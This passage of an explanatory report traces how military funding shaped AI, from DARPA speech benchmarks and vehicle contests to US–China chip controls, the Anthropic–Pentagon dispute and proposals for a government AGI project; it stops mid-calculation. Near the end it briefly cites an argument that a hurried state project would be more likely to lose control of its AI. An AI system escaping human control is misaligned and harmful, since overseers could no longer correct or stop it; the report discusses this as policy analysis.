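The fastest supercomputers of the early 1990s could in principle have finished a training run in a few months, but they cost tens of millions of dollars, and researchers need many runs to find a design that works. Researchers at the time also had no collection of photographs comparable to ImageNet, which depended on the web.

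More support for neural networks in the 1970s might have spread backpropagation years earlier and produced useful small systems. But AlexNet was hardly possible before about 2007, when GPUs had become fast enough and easier to program. ARPA's preference for symbolic AI therefore probably delayed large-scale deep learning by five years at most.

### Speech tests, driverless vehicles and Siri

DARPA's most useful contribution to deep learning may have been a way of measuring progress. The error rates from its speech programme of the 1970s had been hard to compare. In the 1980s Charles Wayne at DARPA and Fred Jelinek at IBM promoted shared tests, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021). Everyone trained on the same data, and the organisers scored the programs on data they had held back, so that a program could not do well simply by memorising the answers.

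*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) credits DARPA's authority and money with making benchmark tests the norm, which helped move AI from symbolic methods to machine learning. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), DARPA's speech programme also led to TIMIT, an influential collection of recorded sentences. In 2009 Hinton's group used TIMIT to show that deep networks could beat established methods of recognising speech sounds.

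The ImageNet contest applied the same approach to photographs. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says that deep learning might have taken many more years to win acceptance without such tests. Civilians were also sharing data by the late 1980s, when David Aha, a graduate student, set up a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. DARPA probably brought rigorous shared testing forward by a few years, mainly in speech and translation.

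DARPA's vehicle contests had a clearer effect on one industry, driverless vehicles. The Autonomous Land Vehicle, the driverless Army vehicle that DARPA funded under Strategic Computing in the 1980s, had managed only a few kilometres across country. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million to the team whose driverless vehicle could complete a 142-mile desert course fastest, but none got further than nine miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford's won $2 million. In 2007 six teams completed a course with traffic.

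Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, later started Google's driverless-car project, now Waymo, and hired most of his early team from the DARPA contests. He believes self-driving cars would not exist without DARPA. That is probably too strong, since a German university team had driven a car from Munich to Denmark in 1995, mostly under computer control. But the German work did not lead to a commercial effort like Google's, so the contests may well have brought the industry forward by several years. They did little for deep learning, because the Stanford car relied on other kinds of machine learning.

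Siri came from a DARPA programme that began in 2003 to build an assistant for office workers and military commanders. The largest project, at the research institute SRI, involved more than 400 researchers. SRI put some of its own money into a simpler assistant for phones and spun it off as a company, which Apple bought in 2010. Alspector and Dietterich note that the product lacked a planned feature that would have let users teach Siri new procedures. Google had offered spoken search on phones since 2008, so a similar assistant would probably have appeared within a few years even without DARPA's funding.

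### Cause, timing, spread and displacement in deep learning

Military rivalry did not cause the main steps after 2000. Competition for customers drove NVIDIA and Google, while the Toronto researchers had worked on neural networks for years out of scientific interest. The Cold War does help explain the Navy's early grants and the size of DARPA's budget. Brook, the vehicle contests and Siri came after the Soviet Union had dissolved, so they are better examples of military funding than of an arms race.

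Without any military funding after 2000, GPUs would have improved at about the same pace, and deep learning would probably have taken off at most a year or two later. But the games industry and the web were built on earlier military contributions to chips, networks and computer graphics.

The results spread quickly. NVIDIA let anyone download CUDA, though it ran only on NVIDIA chips, and the Toronto and Google teams published their methods. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right*, the computing used to train AI models began to grow faster around 2010, when deep learning became popular.

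ARPA's support for symbolic AI drew researchers and computers away from neural networks in the 1960s and 1970s. The agency chose symbolic AI on the advice of leading civilian scientists, and a civilian agency with the same advisers might have made the same mistake. But ARPA provided so much of the funding that researchers who disagreed had few other sources of support.

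## What economic studies find about defence research spending

The dates suggested for the cases so far depend on judgements about what IBM, Bell or a university would have done next. Some economists have instead estimated the average effect of defence research spending by comparing many industries, places or years in which it rose by different amounts.

The main difficulty in measuring the effects of defence research spending is that governments don't hand out research money at random. The money will look more effective than it was if officials favour industries that are already advancing quickly, and less effective if they prop up struggling ones. Economists therefore look for changes in spending caused by something other than the industry's performance, such as a war.

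### Wartime contracts and American electronics

Before the Second World War, the US government paid for very little research outside agriculture. Between 1940 and 1945 a new agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. At the height of the war, the government was funding the research behind nearly one in eight American patents.

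Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, grouped American patents by county and technology, so that electronics in one Massachusetts county was one group, and calculated what share of each group's 1940s patents came from OSRD research. They then compared how patenting changed between 1930 and 1970 in groups with high and low shares. Because they compared changes, a lasting advantage such as having MIT nearby does not distort the result. The method assumes that patenting would have grown at similar rates across the groups without the contracts, as it had before 1940.

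By 1970, the units with the most OSRD research were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than units with none. A doubling of the OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. The effect was strongest in electrical and electronic technology, where it reached about 40 percent by 1970.

The growth continued long after the OSRD closed. Little of it came from the original contractors or from patents that cited OSRD inventions. It was about as large in places that received little government research money after the war. New companies started in these places, and existing ones moved research there. A temporary military programme can therefore have a lasting effect if it starts a local industry.

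Some of this growth may have come at the expense of other places, since patenting fell after the war where the OSRD had funded little. The gains were confined to counties that had been in the top 5 percent for patents before the war. In 1980, counties where the OSRD had funded research for a particular electrical industry had roughly 90 percent more workers in that industry than would otherwise be expected. The employment evidence is weaker because Gross and Sampat had no pre-war employment figures.

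"America, Jump-Started", a study by Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat, compares American patenting with patenting abroad. In the technologies that received the most funding from the wartime Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), American patents had grown over 50 percent more than foreign ones by 1970. The war evidently turned American invention towards electronics and communications for decades. But the comparison doesn't show what American inventors would otherwise have produced in other fields.

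### Crowding in and crowding out

Defence research can crowd out private research by hiring engineers whom companies would have employed. If the number of specialists is fixed, more money may only raise their salaries. But defence research can also increase private research. A company that builds a laboratory for a defence contract can use it for commercial projects, and its engineers can apply what they learned.

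In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used two datasets to find out which effect is larger. One covered 26 industries in 26 countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1987 to 2009, and the other covered about 12,500 French firms from 1980 to 2015.

A country's defence research budget changes with wars, terrorist attacks and elections, and aerospace always gets far more of it than textiles. Moretti and colleagues predicted how much each industry in the OECD countries would receive by combining its country's total budget with the way the United States and France usually divided theirs among industries. They then checked whether private research rose more in the industries with larger predicted increases. This kind of prediction, which economists call an instrumental variable, helps because it is not affected by any decision to favour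 an industry that was doing unusually well or badly in that country.

When government-funded research in an industry increased by 10 percent, privately funded research increased by about 5 percent the following year. The increase for individual French firms was only 1.2 percent, perhaps because part of the benefit went to other firms in the same industry.

American aerospace in 2002 shows what this means in dollars. The government funded $4,306 million of the industry's research, including $3,027 million for defence, and private sources funded $5,349 million. Suppose the defence part rises by 10 percent and other government funding stays the same:

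1. The extra defence research is 10 percent of $3,027 million, or $303 million.
2. That raises all government-funded research in the industry by 303 / 4,306, or 7.0 percent.
3. Moretti and colleagues estimate that private research rises by 0.518 percent for each 1 percent rise in government-funded research. Here it rises by 0.518 × 7.0, or 3.6 percent.
4. That is $195 million of extra private research, or about 64 cents for each extra defence dollar.

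The dollar figure depends heavily on how much companies already spend on research. At the average spending levels in the whole OECD sample, the same 0.518 estimate implies $6 of private research for each public dollar, because private research in most industries is many times larger than public research. The estimate for French firms implies €0.85 for each public euro. The percentage is therefore a better guide than any single dollar figure.

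Moretti and colleagues tested the objection that companies may do more research after an attack because they expect to sell more weapons, whether or not they receive research money. They found that neither military pay nor military purchases other than research predicted private research. In the early chip industry, by contrast, purchases mattered more than grants, probably because the chips were new, while large increases in military buying usually go to existing products.

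The number of research workers also rose by more than their pay, which suggests the money bought more research, not just higher salaries. This evidence is weaker because the estimates that correct for governments' choices were mostly too imprecise to confirm this result.

Public research in one country also raised private research in the same industry in other countries. A government that spends to get ahead may therefore help foreign companies as well. But most of these countries were allies that traded freely, so the effect would probably be weaker between rivals that restrict exports and keep their research secret.

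### Effects on productivity

More research does not necessarily produce more progress. Economists usually measure progress by productivity, which is how much an industry or country produces with a given amount of labour and equipment.

Moretti and colleagues found that defence research modestly raises productivity growth. If spending on it rose permanently by one percentage point of an industry's value added, the industry's productivity growth would increase from 0.98 to 1.06 percent a year. That would be a very large rise in spending, since the American average was only 0.53 percent of value added.

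After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American defence research spending grew from 0.45 to 0.60 percent of GDP in three years. By one estimate, this added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth, which was then about 0.4 percent. If the effect had lasted ten years, it would have raised productivity by 0.05 percent, equal to about six weeks of growth at that rate. The estimate excludes benefits to other industries and benefits that take decades to appear, so the full effect could be larger.

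In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the research budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019. They found 257 large changes and read budget documents, speeches and newspapers to learn the reason for each. They set aside 46 that were responses to the state of the economy, such as extra spending in a recession. The remaining changes had other motives, such as catching up with Soviet missiles or curing cancer. They then tracked productivity for 15 years after each change, to include benefits anywhere in the American economy.

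In their December 2025 version, nondefence research produced large productivity gains, which were barely visible for several years and then grew steadily. A 1 percent increase in government research capital, the accumulated stock of past research, eventually raised productivity by about 0.2 percent. Part of this came from roads, schools and other public works that expanded at the same time. The direct effect of the research was about 0.11 percent.

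That small percentage implies a high return because government research capital is worth only about 6 percent of a year's GDP. In an economy that produces $100 a year, the capital is worth $6, so a 1 percent increase is 6 cents. If output then rises by 0.11 percent, the economy gains 11 cents a year, a return of about 180 percent. Different versions of the calculation gave returns of 140 to 210 percent, before subtracting about 16 percentage points for research that goes out of date.

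The results for defence research were inconclusive. Productivity rose between two and eight years after an increase in defence research spending but then fell back, and the long-run estimates were very imprecise. In one version of the analysis, the direct effect of nondefence research was 0.10 percent, while the 95 percent range for defence research ran from −0.27 to 0.40 percent. Within that range, defence research could have lowered productivity, had no effect, or raised it several times as much as nondefence research did.

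Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, found clearer gains from military spending as a whole. They used American data from 1890 to 2015 and an existing record of news that changed how much military spending people expected. This let them date each change from when people learned of it, often well before the government spent the money. They estimated the total rise in GDP for each dollar the government spent.

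| Time after the news | GDP gained per dollar of government spending |
|---|---|
| At once | $1.00 to $1.35 |
| Second to about fifth year | Less than $1 |
| After eight years | More than $1 |
| Fifteen years | $1.70 to $2.00 |

GDP includes what the government buys. If GDP rises by only $1 for each extra $1 of government purchases, the rest of the economy is producing no more than before, and if it rises by less, the rest is producing less.

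Antolin-Diaz and Surico attribute the later gains to research. Ten years after the news, research was the only kind of public spending still clearly higher. Increases in public research spending with little connection to war had even larger and longer-lasting effects. This supports Robert Higgs's view that the military label on American research mattered little.

Their long-run estimates also have limits. The 125 years contain only about eight separate 15-year periods, and the government spending figures before 1929 are reconstructions. The main result is more convincing because leaving out the Second World War did not change it.

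Some of the rise in output may also have causes other than research. Carl, Coyle and Mereb (2026) found that news of military spending worth 1 percent of GDP raised investment by listed American companies by more than 1 percent over five years. Long-term interest rates had fallen, which made borrowing cheaper for everyone, and defence contractors did not drive the increase in investment. But Antolin-Diaz and Surico found that military spending had almost no effect on interest rates over the longer period they studied, so this explanation may apply only to recent decades.

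### Why the findings differ

Crowding in can occur without a lasting gain in productivity. Moretti's team measured private research one year after a change in public funding. Fieldhouse and Mertens followed the whole economy for 15 years and also found crowding in at first. For each extra dollar of defence research capital, private research capital was up to 85 cents higher after about five years, but it later fell as much as 88 cents below the level they would otherwise have expected. Measuring only one year ahead would miss this later fall.

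The kind of research matters too. When defence budgets rose, up to 66 cents of each extra research dollar went to development, which turns existing knowledge into a particular product. When nondefence budgets rose, up to 32 cents went to basic research, which more people can use. *Government-funded R&D produces long-term productivity gains*, a shorter article by Fieldhouse and Mertens, adds that the military classifies much of what it learns. ARPA's computing office was unusual because it paid for early-stage research and let people publish it, so averages for all defence research probably understate what it achieved per dollar.

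Fifteen years may also be too short to measure the full effect. Gross and Sampat found that the effect of the OSRD contracts was still growing in 1970, 25 years after the war. The increase in patents in 1960 was only two thirds of the increase in 1970.

In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy suggests another possible reason why Moretti's team found a larger productivity gain from defence research than Fieldhouse and Mertens did, which is that the OECD estimates may include some civilian research. This is plausible because in American budgets, nondefence research capital also grew after an increase in defence research, by up to 93 cents for each defence dollar. Moretti's team did not compare defence research with civilian research, so their results don't show that a government seeking more innovation should choose defence research.

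### Rivalry, computing and civilian budgets

All these studies measure spending, only some of which came from rivalry between states. The American increase after 2001 was a response to terrorism. Moretti and colleagues note that Spain's military research grew after a conservative government took office in 1996, and that Germany's grew after it founded a joint arms agency with France. The estimates also leave out the effects of rivalry outside research budgets, such as the export controls that held back Soviet computing.

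None of the studies isolates general-purpose computing either. The OECD estimates are averages over 26 industries, and the largest share of defence research goes to aerospace. The results on wartime electronics are more closely related to computing, but they also cover fields such as radar and radio, and the Army paid for ENIAC under its own contract. National productivity is an even less direct measure, because a new kind of computer raises productivity only after many businesses have learned to use it. Military funding could make a computer available five years earlier without visibly affecting productivity for another ten years.

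Defence budgets also leave out civilian research that governments fund because of military rivalry. Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA and the National Science Foundation as nondefence, although both gained from the American response to Sputnik. Part of the high return on nondefence research may therefore be a benefit of the Cold War. When they used only changes in NASA's budget, they found about the same long-run rise in productivity as for all nondefence research.

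According to Gross and Sampat, the economists Shawn Kantor and Alex Whalley showed that manufacturing output, employment and productivity grew faster in counties where space-race research took place, both during the race and afterwards. As with the OSRD contracts, some of this growth could have shifted from other counties, so estimating a national gain from these local ones requires further assumptions.

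When Fieldhouse and Mertens left NASA out, the estimated return on the other civilian agencies' research was about as high as with NASA included, though less certain. Space-race research was apparently no more productive per dollar than research in medicine or basic science. If so, the rivalry helped mainly by making more money available, and a country that spent as much on civilian research without a rival could expect similar gains.

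## Who pays for AI in the US–China rivalry, and what the rivalry has changed

In the early 1960s the American government bought nearly every chip that manufacturers could make, but companies now pay for most AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026 on data centres, equipment and other long-lasting assets. That is nearly three times as much as two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). The Pentagon's latest request for AI, which Congress has not approved, is about a fifteenth of the four companies' planned 2026 spending. So far, rivalry with China has affected who can buy advanced chips much more than how much money goes into AI.

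### What the Pentagon requested

The Pentagon first gave AI and autonomous systems their own budget line in its fiscal 2026 request. It asked for $13.4 billion, including $9.4 billion for aerial drones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025).

The request for 2027 was much larger. The *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $46 billion for AI computing infrastructure, $2.4 billion for a largely classified programme called AI-enabled deterrence, and $0.5 billion for smaller AI projects. These add up to $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of a total request of $1,450 billion. The Pentagon also requested $53.6 billion for drones and defences against them.

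Other totals differ because they cover different spending. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, gives a combined $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, reports $29.5 billion for supercomputing. These figures may overlap, so adding them could count the same money twice.

Almost all the new money depended on a separate $350 billion bill. Republicans hoped to pass it through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Senators who write the defence budget were already doubtful in June (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). In November the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

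The Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion into its regular defence bill. The committee's *Defense, 2027* lists $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an extra $3 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. That group received $225.9 million in 2026 and had requested $54.6 billion for 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

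In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) examined 1,743 federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 that mentioned AI in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion to these contracts. The contracts could eventually be worth $91.8 billion, nearly 99 percent of it from the Defense Department, but most of that depends on future orders. The four technology companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, it takes them a little over three days to spend as much as the government had committed.

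| Spending | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Federal AI contracts, September 2023 to March 2026 | $7.2 billion | Money committed under contracts that mention AI |
| Pentagon request, 2026 | $13.4 billion | AI and autonomous systems, mostly drones |
| Pentagon request, 2027 | $48.9 billion | AI computing and projects, without drones; not approved |
| Four American companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | All capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses |
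| Leading Chinese technology companies, 2026 | $140–165 billion | All capital spending, as forecast by the credit-rating agency Moody's |

The company totals overstate AI spending, but not by enough to change the comparison. Investment in American computing infrastructure reached 1.4 percent of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of studies by the research group Epoch AI.

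Companies expect to earn this money back from customers. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. But Fitzgerald found that the four companies had only $62 billion left after capital spending over the previous twelve months, down 70 percent from a year earlier. If investors lose patience, government money could matter more.

### What China spends

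Moody's expects the leading Chinese technology companies to raise their capital spending from roughly $65 billion in 2025 to $140–165 billion in 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese cloud firms AI spending to trail US peers* (2026). It expects the six largest American cloud companies to spend more than $785 billion, about five times as much. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, may account for up to $70 billion of the Chinese total, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Alibaba invested 126 billion yuan (about €15 billion) in the year to March 2026, up from 86 billion yuan the year before, according to BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026).

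There is no comparable figure for the Chinese military. Chinese companies also receive state support, so public and private money are harder to tell apart than in the United States. The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* asks whether state investment can create enough paying customers to attract private money. InnoLight, a Chinese company whose optical parts connect chips in data centres, earned almost 95 percent of its revenue abroad in the first half of 2026. Its foreign sales roughly tripled, while sales in mainland China grew by less than 8 percent.

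### Scharre's case against the term "arms race"

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), thinks people misuse the term "arms race" for AI. He told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that scholars define an arms race as unusually high defence spending driven by competition between two countries. Bloomberg had estimated a couple of years earlier that AI took about 1 percent of the American defence budget. In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Scharre argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with many uses besides military ones.

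Scharre calls the rivalry an "adoption competition". He expects both armed forces to have access to roughly the same technology, and thinks the US military is at least five years behind the leading companies in using it. He therefore thinks a six- to twelve-month lead for American AI companies matters less than whether officers find good ways to use AI.

Others have long used the stronger term, "arms race". In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons. In 2020 Will Roper, then in charge of buying equipment for the US Air Force, warned of a "digital arms race with China". The 2027 budget request fits that term better than earlier budgets did. Its AI and drone programmes would together take 7 percent of the Pentagon's budget, and the autonomous warfare group's funding would grow about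 240-fold. But Congress has so far offered only a small part of that increase, so Scharre's description still fits the funding better.

Scharre fears a race for speed, in which armies let machines make decisions because a rival's machines react faster. Such a race could be dangerous without costing much. It would do little to advance general AI, because the armed forces would mostly adapt models that companies had already developed for other customers.

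### Contracts, data centres and police cameras

Fear of China helped AI companies sell to the Pentagon. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Defense Department's AI request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures use a narrower count than those for later years. During the same period, Palantir and Scale AI, which both warned officials about China, won large defence contracts. One Palantir agreement is worth up to $10 billion.

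The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for faster approval of data centres and power supplies, fewer regulations and more government purchases of AI. But the building boom was already under way about a year before the plan. Epoch AI found that the record power capacity of a single AI data centre had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Faster permits will speed up AI only where permits are holding back construction, and Denford and colleagues note that projects also need approval from local governments.

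China's government has focused on spreading AI through the economy. Its main national plan, the AI+ Initiative, promotes AI in many industries and does not mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also finds no concerted effort to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a state project to build AGI would probably need.

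The best evidence that Chinese government purchases have advanced commercial AI comes from facial recognition. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, studied companies that sold facial recognition software to Chinese police forces. Companies working for forces with many surveillance cameras could train their software on far more video than those working for forces with few. The economists compared companies' software releases before and after they won contracts. Companies with access to more police data went on to produce substantially more commercial software.

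The data helped because a program that can pick out a suspect can also recognise a bank customer. This spillover differs from the one in the early chip industry, where government orders lowered manufacturing costs. But the police wanted to watch people inside China, so military competition did not cause these purchases. The finding may also apply less to language models, since companies can train those largely on web text and data they buy or create.

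### How the American chip controls work

Rivalry had a more direct effect in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Transformer reports that officials wanted to slow China's progress, partly because some believed the first country to build AGI could gain lasting dominance. Chip companies had no commercial reason to ask for such limits. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, has called the controls "misguided".

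The controls limit China's computing power, or compute, in two ways. Chinese companies cannot freely buy the best foreign chips, and Chinese chipmakers cannot freely buy the machines and parts they need to make equally good ones. One scarce part is high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and supplies it with data.

Memory matters because a chip can calculate only as fast as memory supplies the data. Suppose a language model's weights take up 100 gigabytes, and the chip must read all of them to produce each word. If the memory delivers 2,000 gigabytes a second, each word takes at least 100/2,000 = 0.05 seconds, so the chip can produce at most 20 words a second. Doubling the processor's speed would not help. A chip can serve many users with each reading of the weights, but it then needs more memory to keep track of their conversations.

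Epoch AI compared the amount of usable high-bandwidth memory available to Nvidia and to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. It also compared how much computing power each company gets from a gigabyte of memory. Multiplying the two gaps gives the difference in total output:

| Year | Nvidia's lead in memory | Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte | Nvidia's lead in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
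| 2026 | 73 times | Nearly 3 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 (forecast) | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Chinese factories are expected to make much more memory by 2028, but Nvidia's processors are improving faster than Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as it could get at home, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

These figures exaggerate the gap between the countries because they cover only two companies. China has other chipmakers, and Chinese companies also use foreign chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* measures the country's supply in "H100-equivalents", so a chip with half the maximum speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as 0.5. But maximum speed does not measure how well the chips work together, and American officials have no reliable record of the computing power that Chinese companies use.

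Individual data centres are easier to measure. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Electricity and buildings seem to be a smaller problem for China. At the end of 2025 it had 28 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds, more than half the American total of 52.

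### Why Chinese models are only months behind

The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best public American models on 3 December. Kimi is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights and run it. The gap depends on the task. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

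Part of the explanation is that computing power grows so fast that a large gap amounts to a fairly short delay. The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger, which is nearly four doublings:

3.8 × 7 months ≈ 27 months.

Horinger therefore has about as much computing power as the largest site had in the summer of 2024. The delay in hardware and the delay in models still differ by about two years.

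This may be partly because American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers, so they do not have 14 times as much for training each model. Chinese researchers can also learn from methods that others publish, and they train on foreign chips when they can get them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented compared with Nvidia's CUDA, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few more years.

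### Did the controls slow China or help its chipmakers?

The controls probably did both. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argues for keeping them. It estimates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than its own factories could produce until at least 2028. If Chinese companies would have bought chips on that scale, the controls have deprived them of a great deal of computing power.

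The shortage also gave Chinese companies a reason to use the computing power they had more carefully. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reports in *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* that models designed to need less computing power have become more popular. Chinese chips now run some widely used models and have begun to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. But the controls are not the only cause of these changes, since China was developing its own chips years before the AI boom, and any company benefits from lower costs.

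The best public Chinese models are only months behind American ones, so the controls have probably delayed them by less than a year. The controls may have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments their researchers can run. Some of the efficient methods spread abroad with the open-weight models, so a policy meant to slow one country may have slightly helped developers elsewhere. The Western controls on the Soviet Union had no such benefit, because Soviet engineers were mostly copying older foreign machines.

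American officials and executives disagree about whether the controls help the United States win. David Sacks, who served as President Trump's AI adviser, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, both present their policy as the way to beat China. Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own, while Amodei has called for tighter controls.

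China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, AI agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. CNAS described the draft as a possible shift away from China's long-standing support for open-weight models. Moonshot nevertheless released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November. If the final rules discouraged such releases, Chinese advances would spread more slowly, and both countries would be sharing less AI because of their rivalry.

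### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Military demand does not always suit the companies that develop AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and in 2026 labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Denford and colleagues write that this effectively ended Anthropic's work with the whole federal government.

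Courts disagreed about two versions of the label, which rested on different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the other, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

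IBM could hardly have risked such a dispute in the early 1950s, when most of its computing revenue came from SAGE. Anthropic had other customers and investors. In August 2026, months after the dispute began, Epoch AI used the company's expansion as a case study and concluded that financing was unlikely to limit growth in computing power for leading AI models in the near future. The government can still slow a company by other means, but losing military orders no longer determines whether the company can develop its next model.

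### How companies use talk of a race

Robert Cooper of DARPA presented Japan as a threat in 1983, although he privately thought its project was on the wrong path. AI companies have also pointed to foreign rivals when seeking government money. According to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government. One official later concluded that the claim about China was a sales pitch.

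More recently, companies have used China as an argument against regulation. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In its comments on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support requests for faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz started a political fund that raised over $100 million and promised to oppose policies that would help China gain AI superiority.

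The same argument can also support regulation of a competitor's market. The tighter chip controls Anthropic calls for could hurt Nvidia's sales and Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Transformer has a conflict of interest too, which it discloses. Its main funder also paid for two of the research organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy towards China.

None of this proves that the companies are insincere. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI, and Chinese models are close behind American ones. But some of the claims about China's plans or spending were unreliable. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. By 2026, American technology companies were investing about five times as much as Chinese ones, though Wang's figure is several years old and may count different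 spending.

Talk of a race can also create the rivalry it describes. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the US released its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

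## How much a government-led AI race could add to the pace

American companies are paying for the AI boom, but some people expect the government to take charge of it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expects the leading AI companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. The companies might stay private and work with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Aschenbrenner calls this mainly a forecast, but he also thinks no private company could protect superintelligence (AI much smarter than people) from Chinese spies.

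In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended above all that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the American effort that built the atomic bomb. The public computing plans announced since the recommendation are far smaller. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported plans for nine Energy Department supercomputers funded with public and private money, the largest with 100,000 GPUs.

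### Would informed governments race at all?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for such a race are also reasons to avoid it. They accept for the sake of argument that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If so, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it finished. A hurried project would also be more likely to lose control of its AI. Even if the project kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

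They illustrate the choice with a simple game. If both states hold back, each gets 10 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. A state that holds back can expect 10p points, while a state that races can expect

2p + 1 × (1 − p) = 1 + p.

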